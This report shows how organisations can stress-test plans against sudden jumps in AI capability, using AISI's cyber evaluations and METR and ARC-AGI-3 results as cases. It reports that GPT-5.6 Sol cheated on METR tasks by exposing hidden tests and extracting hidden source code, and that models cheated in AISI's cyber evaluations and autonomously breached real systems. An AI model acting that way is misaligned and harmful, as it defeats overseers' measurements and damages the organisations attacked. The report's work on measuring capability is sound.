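# Testing organisational plans against sudden jumps in AI capability

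## Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

Organisations that use artificial intelligence, or have to defend themselves against people who use it, usually plan around a single expectation of how fast it will improve. A software firm may base its hiring on that expectation, and a ministry may base a three-year security budget on it. An external evaluation, which is a test of an AI model's abilities by a body other than its developer, may then show that the model can already do things the organisation had not expected until the year after next. METR, an American research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both run such tests. A working definition of a capability shock is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large relative to the trend or forecast a plan relies on, and that arrives faster than the plan can adjust. The field has not settled on the term.

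Planners can use forecasts, scenarios and stress tests to think about a sudden jump in AI capability, but the three are easy to confuse. A forecast is a statement of how likely something is, such as a 20 per cent chance that by next December a model can do a week's programming unaided. A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future, which planners use to examine decisions, not to predict what will happen. For example, a firm might suppose that the model arrives in March and a competitor gets it first, then ask what it would wish it had done by then. In a stress test, planners check whether a plan or institution still meets a stated standard under a severe but plausible scenario. The firm might test whether it could still cover its wages in September if that model came on the market in March.

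The case for using other methods as well as forecasts is that forecasts fail at turning points. Pierre Wack, who ran business-environment planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Tomorrow mostly resembles today, so people come to rely on forecasts, which then break down when conditions change. One of his examples is an aggregate forecast, which pools many people's or models' forecasts, here by taking the median. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

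AI has been harder still to forecast. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the pooled forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. They advise using forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" and no longer optimising around a single date. (Language models did the primary drafting of that study, with human researchers directing and checking.) Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still see real predictive signal in some inputs, such as trends in computing power, so a planner can still use a forecast as the baseline from which a shock departs.

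### Scenario planning

Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s. According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn's sketches of alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union convinced the US Air Force that some sequences of events could end much better than others. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text that Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, credits to a 1967 book by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, answers the criticism that scenarios predict badly by saying that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device". Wack's colleagues at Shell's French company knew Kahn's work and tried the method on oil. In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management one family of scenarios in which oil supply broke down around 1975 and prices climbed,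 and another in which enough oil somehow kept flowing. The breakdown came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios. Wack, who is describing his own department's success, admits that in the months after the 1972 presentation no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on it.

Wack's account of his failures is as useful as his account of the famous success. His first attempt combined two open questions about France, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the oil market, into a grid of four futures. Managers could not use it, because the strategies it suggested were obvious and contradicted one another. The planners made progress when they separated what had in effect already happened from what was still open. For example, he writes that once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Benares,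 downstream, about a week later. The factors still open are the critical uncertainties, which are both influential and hard to predict, and so are good dimensions along which scenarios can differ.

Planners have to limit the number of factors they include, because each one multiplies the number of possible scenarios. Convergence Analysis counts nine scenarios from two factors with three values each, 486 from the factors in one study of European competition law, and more than 15 million from a list of 14 factors in a study of AI risk. Varying one factor at a time keeps the number manageable but misses how the factors interact. For example, an organisation may be able to handle a fast gain in capability if only a few vetted customers have the model, but the same gain may be ruinous if everyone has it.

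Shell's planners also wrote what they called phantom scenarios, in which the oil shock arrived 5 or 15 years late. They did not believe these scenarios, but wanted to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a shock that did not come when expected. Any plan for sudden AI progress carries the same risk.

### Stress tests after 2008

The stress tests that banks ran before the financial crisis were too mild. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, reports that "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and that boards and senior managers often dismissed harsher ones as implausible. In February 2009 American regulators launched their own test, described in the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).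 The 19 largest bank holding companies projected their losses and revenues over two years under a baseline, which was the average of three published sets of professional forecasts, and under a "more adverse" recession. Any bank whose capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) would fall short in the adverse case had to raise more. The regulators wanted that case to be "severe but plausible" rather than the worst imaginable, and the phrase has remained the standard.

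The baseline had American unemployment averaging 8.8 per cent in 2010, and the adverse scenario had it at 10.3 per cent. To judge how severe the adverse scenario was, the Federal Reserve looked at how wrong one long-running set of forecasts had been since the late 1970s, and put the chance of unemployment at least that high at roughly 10 per cent. Forecasters' own stated odds implied about a 15 per cent chance of a recession as bad as the scenario in both growth and unemployment. Others can copy this method by starting from the pooled forecast, finding out how far such forecasts have missed in the past, and setting the shock at a miss that happens about one time in ten.

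Sarma and colleagues write that the AI field lacks resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' accuracy. Even in banking, with decades of data, the Basel Committee concluded that estimating the probability of a stress event in advance is problematic, because the statistical relationships behind the estimate tend to break down under stress. People have long disagreed about whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all, and Millett devotes a paper to the question. A rough figure like the 10 per cent above seems worth having, as long as planners use it only to avoid choosing too mild a shock.

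A stress scenario also becomes less severe as forecasts worsen. By the time the Federal Reserve published the design of its stress test in late April 2009, forecasters had raised their figure for 2010 unemployment from 8.8 to 9.3 per cent in about two months, a third of the way to the test's "more adverse" case.

A stress test needs a pass mark as well as a scenario. Bank supervisors use a hurdle rate, which the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) defines as the level of capital that is acceptable after the projected losses. A company or ministry has to set its own pass mark, such as restoring its main service within 48 hours or keeping six months of cash. Without one, the exercise becomes a discussion of a scenario, which can't by itself show whether the plan is adequate, because a scenario "is not a forecast", as the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025)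 says of its own.

A reverse stress test starts from the plan's failure and works back to the smallest shock that would cause it. The Basel Committee found that before the 2008 financial crisis, most senior bankers saw little value in the exercise because failure seemed so remote. A plan that depends on AI might fail once models are six months ahead of the trend, and planners can identify that threshold before they agree on how likely models are to reach it.

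### Time horizons and the size of a jump

"Six months ahead of the trend" needs a trend in something measurable. One common choice is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the stated level. A 50 per cent time horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may take minutes or all night.

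Testers also report an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter for the same model because reliability drops as tasks get longer. A firm that wants to hand over work without checking it should use the 80 per cent figure, and may need a higher success rate still. A firm worried about attackers should use the 50 per cent figure, because an attacker can often try again, and three independent attempts at even odds give at least one success 87.5 per cent of the time. Mixing the two figures can make capability appear to jump when the model has not changed. If a model has an 80 per cent horizon of 45 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of four hours, a chart that switches from the first to the second shows a fivefold increase.

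Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their trend is naturally described by a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A new record means little by itself, because records are normal on a rising trend. If the old record is two hours and the trend value for today is four hours, a new model at three hours beats the record by half but is still behind the trend. Individual models also scatter above and below any trend line, so even a result above the line counts as a departure only if the gap is large compared with the usual scatter and the error in the test.

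The gap is easiest to use when converted into time:

months ahead of trend = doubling time × log₂(measured value ÷ trend value)

The formula follows from the trend. If the trend stands at *T* hours today and doubles every *D* months, it will reach *T* × 2^(*t*/*D*) hours in *t* months. Setting that equal to the measured value and solving for *t* gives the number of months the trend would have taken to reach that value anyway.

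In a hypothetical case, the trend implies a time horizon of 4 hours, but an external evaluation of the model finds 16 hours. That is two doublings above the trend, so with a doubling time of 4 months, the model has arrived 8 months early.

That figure depends on the accuracy of its inputs. With a doubling time of seven months, the same 16 hours would be 14 months ahead. With a doubling time of four months, if the test's margin of error is 8 to 32 hours, the lead is between 4 and 12 months. The formula also applies only to quantities that can keep doubling, so it can't be used with a percentage score on an exam, which stops at 100.

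### Five quantities that describe a shock

Size is one of five quantities a planner needs to turn a test result into a scenario. The table lists all five and continues the invented case of a company that reviews its plan every three months and takes nine months to change its systems.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Distance from the trend, in months | 8 months ahead |
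| Speed | Calendar time over which the gain arrived | 3 months, between two plan reviews |
| Breadth | Range of tasks that show the gain | Programming and hacking, but not legal work |
| Diffusion lag | Delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to users, rivals or attackers | 6 months |
| Persistence | How long results stay above the old trend | Unknown until later models appear |

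How abrupt the change was depends on both its size and its speed. If the previous test, three months earlier, was exactly on trend, the field has made 11 months of expected progress in three. Whether that amounts to a capability shock depends on the plan. This company needs nine months to change its systems, but the diffusion lag is only six months, so it will be exposed for three. A competitor that can make the same change in four weeks would finish within the lag, so the jump would not be a shock for it.

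Surveyed experts seem to expect long diffusion lags. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may come from the wording, since Sarma and colleagues also note that rephrasing a question about a single milestone can move answers by ten to fifteen years. A planner should still estimate the lag separately for each group that matters, because attackers, for example, do not wait for a procurement cycle.

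Persistence is the hardest to judge on the day of the result. Some of a jump may come from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. A better harness can raise an unchanged model's score, and the lead then shrinks when someone repeats the test with the old harness. If the gain is real, the lead depends on how later models progress. If they stall at 16 hours, the trend catches up in eight months. If the figure keeps doubling every four months from the higher level, the lead stays at eight months. If the doubling time drops to three months, the lead grows by another four months every year, so a plan that brings its dates forward only once will soon be out of date again.

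Nobody can tell these cases apart at once, so planners choose triggers in advance. A trigger is an observable result that sets off a stated action or a review of the plan. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume slow progress should revisit that assumption when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. The company in the table might choose an earlier trigger, such as two external evaluations in a row with results more than six months ahead of trend. It would then start the nine-month change without waiting for the next annual budget.

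## Claude Mythos Preview: a cyber test result above the trend

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. AISI tested it and found it well above a trend it had fitted two months earlier. Planners rarely get such a clear case, where an outside tester had already measured the trend and could test the new model within weeks. But AISI could not say precisely how large the jump was, because the model succeeded even on the longest tasks in AISI's main set of tests.

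### How AISI measures cyber ability

AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and uses two kinds of test. One is a suite of just under a hundred narrow tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, often to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts the tasks into four levels, from those suited to a technical person who knows little about security to those that need an expert with at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

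AISI also estimates an 80 per cent time horizon from the narrow suite. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) sets out the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so this limits how much work it can do). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve through the best models at each date to estimate the horizon's doubling time.

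The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must take over through a long chain of steps. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a range, 40 times the limit on a narrow task. AISI did not try to calculate time horizons from the ranges because there are only two.

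### The April and May results

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. DSIT, the British science and technology department to which AISI belongs, published that figure the next month in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At eight months per doubling, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year; at 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold. Anyone who planned on the figure published in December was therefore well behind AISI's own view before Mythos Preview appeared.

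Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also tested in April, then substantially exceeded both trends. The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model was left out. AISI also calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of software work. In May, AISI could not yet tell whether the two new models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

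OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's lead after about three weeks, which makes it hard to dismiss the Mythos Preview result as a quirk of one company's model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's success rate on AISI's advanced expert tasks as 71.4 per cent, against 68.6 for Mythos Preview. This gap is smaller than the one between AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, so a planner should treat the two models as level.

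The results on "The Last Ones" show how the choice of measure affects the apparent size of a jump. (Open-weight models are those whose internal parameters anyone can download.)

| Model | Released or tested | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
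| GPT-5.5 | April–May 2026 | – | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Complete runs, which no model could achieve in February, became possible in April. The average number of steps completed was already rising, by about five in the three months before Opus 4.6 and then by six in the next two months. That is faster, but it looks much less like a sudden jump than the change in complete runs does. Complete runs matter to an attacker who needs the whole network, while average steps are more useful to a defender who wants early warning, because they were rising before any model finished.

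Ten runs also leave a lot of room for chance. If a model finishes three runs in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. For six in ten, it is 26 to 88 per cent. These intervals overlap so much that the range result alone doesn't establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", where the earlier version had got stuck. The newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved further on in its development. AISI had measured higher ability without a product launch, so an organisation that reviews its plan only when a company launches a model could miss such a gain.

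### What the tests leave out

The ranges were easier to attack than a real target would be, so the results make the models look more dangerous than they are. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off security alerts. The models also started with network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain, and AISI had designed the ranges to contain a route to the goal. From the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once inside. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

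Other omissions cause the tests to understate Mythos Preview's ability. The longest task in the narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even within the token limit, so AISI could not use the suite to find where it would start to fail. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI also used a simple harness, and a better one would probably have raised the scores. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), which compares seven earlier models on the same two ranges, found that performance rose with computing effort without levelling off.

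The token limit may also make progress look slower than it is. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit narrows the measured gap between them. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier capability appears to advance. Planners who use the 4.7-month figure are therefore relying on a measurement of models working under a tight token limit.

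Some weaknesses could make the result too high or too low. Experts may have misjudged how long the untimed tasks take, and a larger sample of long tasks could be easier or harder for AI than AISI's six. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which would inflate scores wherever testers missed it.

These errors do not cancel out, because they matter to different organisations. The result overstates the risk to a bank with a security team on duty all night, because the test networks had no such team. The test networks are more like those of a small firm that nobody monitors. For that firm, the bigger concern is that the tests limited time and computing, so the result could understate the risk.

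### From test results to real networks

Within days, on 15 April, the British minister Liz Kendall wrote an open letter to business leaders, citing AISI's finding and saying that capabilities were now doubling every four months, down from eight. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* (2026), she urged boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and not leave it to their IT teams, and recommended rehearsing the response to an attack and considering insurance. Kendall asked firms to plan for rapid gains over the following year, but none of these measures depends on how large or fast the gains are, so a firm could adopt them all and still not know whether its plan would work if the next jump came in three months.

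Anthropic had meanwhile started Project Glasswing, which gave some of the largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws Mythos Preview could find. Governments also used frontier models defensively. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) reports that two British pilot schemes had used them to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. This count is limited evidence of the size of the jump in capability, because it depends on how much software people search and there is no matching count of what older tools would have found in the same systems.

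Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe in the first few weeks after a launch is weak evidence about a model's ability, because criminals need time to adopt a tool and companies put safeguards on the versions they sell. It is better evidence that harm does not immediately follow a test result, so a scenario should include a delay between the two.

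Models later got into real systems. ITPro reports that OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database, and that four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems. The AI agents acted autonomously, without a criminal directing them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that by December an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Planners can't calculate a success rate from these incidents because they don't show how often such attacks fail.

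### How long before others have it

Developers of a closed model can monitor customers, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw access. They lose most of these controls once they release a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies privately. For attackers, the diffusion lag is therefore largely the time until an open-weight model matches the closed model's capability.

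AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured that lag by matching each open model to a closed model with similar performance and counting the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had found for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

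All the closed models in that comparison came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided an early check. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the American government's testing centre, CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month.

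Measured from the first complete run, the lag was a little over three months. By average steps, Kimi K3 was barely ahead of Opus 4.6, which was five months old, and the best American models were averaging 28.5 steps by then. On a separate set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Open models can evidently succeed occasionally long before they are as reliable as the leading models.

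Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, 20 independent attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The attempts need not cost much. AISI put a full-length range run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts are less promising against a monitored network, because each failure may alert the defenders.

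### A harder test in December

After April, AISI built tougher ranges because networks without defences could no longer show differences between the best models. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design and build. It simulates a research company with stronger security controls and automated protection on its machines, and AISI did not deliberately include a way through it. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

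AISI announced on 1 December that two models had got through its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said that the models had carried out original security research to get through, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

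The test still had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026), quotes AISI as describing this starting point as "a position of assumped compromise". The error weakens the claim that the models could have broken in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error explains less of the difference between the models.

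Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, assuming a lag of four to six months.

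In May, it was still unclear to planners whether Mythos Preview was a one-off. December's result is good evidence that it wasn't, though progress in between was uneven. Epoch AI describes the cyber gains of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, as modest. AISI's forecasting record may be more useful to planners. According to the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026), AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them. Planners with less information than AISI should expect their forecasts to be at least as far off.

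"Zero Energy" can't show how large the second jump was. One model failed every run and its successor passed every run, so the test shows only that the range's difficulty lies between the two models' abilities.

### Settings for a scenario

The narrow suite allows a rough estimate of the size of April's jump. Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. If Mythos Preview's was eight hours, the length at which AISI's longest tasks begin, the increase would have taken 4.7 × log₂(480 ÷ 16), or about 23 months, on the February trend. It took seven months, which would put Mythos Preview 16 months ahead. On the older trend, with a doubling time of eight months, the lead would be 32 months.

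A lead of 16 months is probably too high, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the leading cyber model at the time, so the trend line must have been above it. The lead changes by 4.7 months for each factor of two by which either horizon is wrong. If the trend in September was at 32 minutes, the lead falls to 11 months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was also only four hours, it falls to about seven. With the original starting point and a 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview, which the suite is too short to rule out, the lead rises to 21 months.

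Those figures give three versions of the shock. The other settings in the table come from the range results and the measured lags, except the severe setting for breadth, which goes beyond anything AISI had tested.

| Quantity | Mild | Central | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 months ahead | 11 months ahead | 21 months ahead |
| Breadth | Attacks on weakly defended networks | Attacks on hardened networks that nobody is watching | Attacks on networks with a capable security team |
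| Lag before open-weight models follow | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Persistence | Later models stall until the trend catches up | The lead stays the same | A second jump follows after 5 months |

In every version, the jump takes about two months, the time between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It covers only cyber work, because AISI's suite tests nothing else. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software results, the doubling time shortened only from 4.2 to 4 months. That gives no reason to assume an equal jump in software ability, but it doesn't rule out a jump, because one new model can only slightly move a trend fitted over many months.

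An organisation that needs nine months to change its systems would be exposed to attackers using open-weight models for two months in the mild version, four in the central one and six in the severe one. In the severe version, the second jump arrives in the fifth month, while the organisation is still responding to the first.

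## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: a real jump or a change of measurement

A test score can rise because the model improved or because the test changed. The cyber result for Mythos Preview was fairly easy to interpret, because AISI had given earlier models the same kind of tasks under the same token limit. Two later results for OpenAI models were harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9 per cent on the same games with a different harness.

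### Three time horizons for one model

METR gives a model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers then check any runs in which the model may have cheated, and METR normally counts cheating as failure. Finally, METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length.

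METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

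| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

All three rules for scoring the attempts in which Sol cheated have faults. Counting them as failures may make the horizon too short, because Sol might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it never did. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks that were too hard for it, excluding them also removes mostly failures and makes the horizon too long. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which shows that the remaining data barely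 limit the estimate.

With a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about 18 months of progress, so the scoring rule alone could determine whether a planner sees a shock. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That evidence seems adequate for METR's main question, which was whether Sol could automate AI research. It is weaker for a planner looking for a break in the trend, because the trend can't be evidence that nothing broke it, and OpenAI is not an independent source on its own model. OpenAI also had the right to review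 and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. METR's standard rule therefore shows no sign of a jump in June, although the interval is wide enough that one could have occurred.

### The shortage of long tasks

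Cheating distorted the estimate so much partly because METR has few long tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, testers need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50 per cent point lies beyond the data, and one or two results can move it by many hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it gave the horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had run into the same problem when it tested the same model on its narrow cyber suite.

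A lower bound can still show that a model has passed a company's trigger. If the trigger is 12 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" is enough. But the company can't calculate how many months ahead of trend the model is, because the true figure could be anything from 16 hours up.

Planners also can't treat a lack of new METR results as evidence that nothing has changed. In mid-August, the latest model on METR's chart was one added on 8 May, and METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

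METR can write longer tasks, but it then has to show that the new measurements are comparable with the old ones. When it introduced its current suite in January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Whenever a tester changes a test, planners should look for this kind of overlap and, if there is none, treat the new scores as a separate series.

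### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model copes with something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* as a collection of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It scores commercial models on 55 unpublished games.

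ARC Prize scores efficiency on each level a model completes by dividing a typical human's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent on that level. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

These rules can make steady progress look sudden. If each successive model completes one more level of a five-level game at human pace, the scores are 7, 20, 40, 67 and 100 per cent. If a model that needs four times as many actions as a person on a level halves that number, its score on the level rises from 6 to 25 per cent, and halving it again raises the score to 100. The last column of the table below shows the square root of each score, which roughly undoes the squaring.

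| 2026 | Model with the best score | Score | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 7% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 28% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 55% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 79% |

Squaring exaggerates the jump, but even after this correction, the best score rose by 5 points between March and June and by 67 between June and September.

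Researchers had argued about the same problem a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed abilities that were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from strict scoring, and showed that much of the abruptness disappeared with partial credit. For example, if a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, raising its accuracy on each digit from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent raises its score from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent.

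*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models stayed at the level of guessing until their training reached a certain point. Strict scoring can also be the right choice. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number has no use for nine correct digits, and complete runs on AISI's cyber range mattered to attackers for the same reason.

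### What the harness changes

ARC Prize's original harness was deliberately plain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this held Sol back. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

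OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material so that the model did not lose it. Sol itself was unchanged, but its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. In July, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up, saying that fair comparisons require the same conditions for every company's models.

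By September ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the Standard harness, which lets any model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and for the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

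The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol, and the other 37 points of the gap come from the Provider Adapter.

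The scores for Sol and Astra with the better memory come from different sets of games. OpenAI reports 38.3 per cent for Sol on the public games, while Astra's lowest Provider Adapter score on the unpublished games was 96.7 per cent. ARC Prize now describes the public set as harder, but Sol and Opus 4.8 both scored higher on it than on the unpublished games. If that also holds with the better memory, Sol would have scored below 38.3 per cent on the unpublished games, and Astra's gain would be at least 58 points. Astra is therefore far ahead of Sol with either harness, which is good evidence that the model itself improved.

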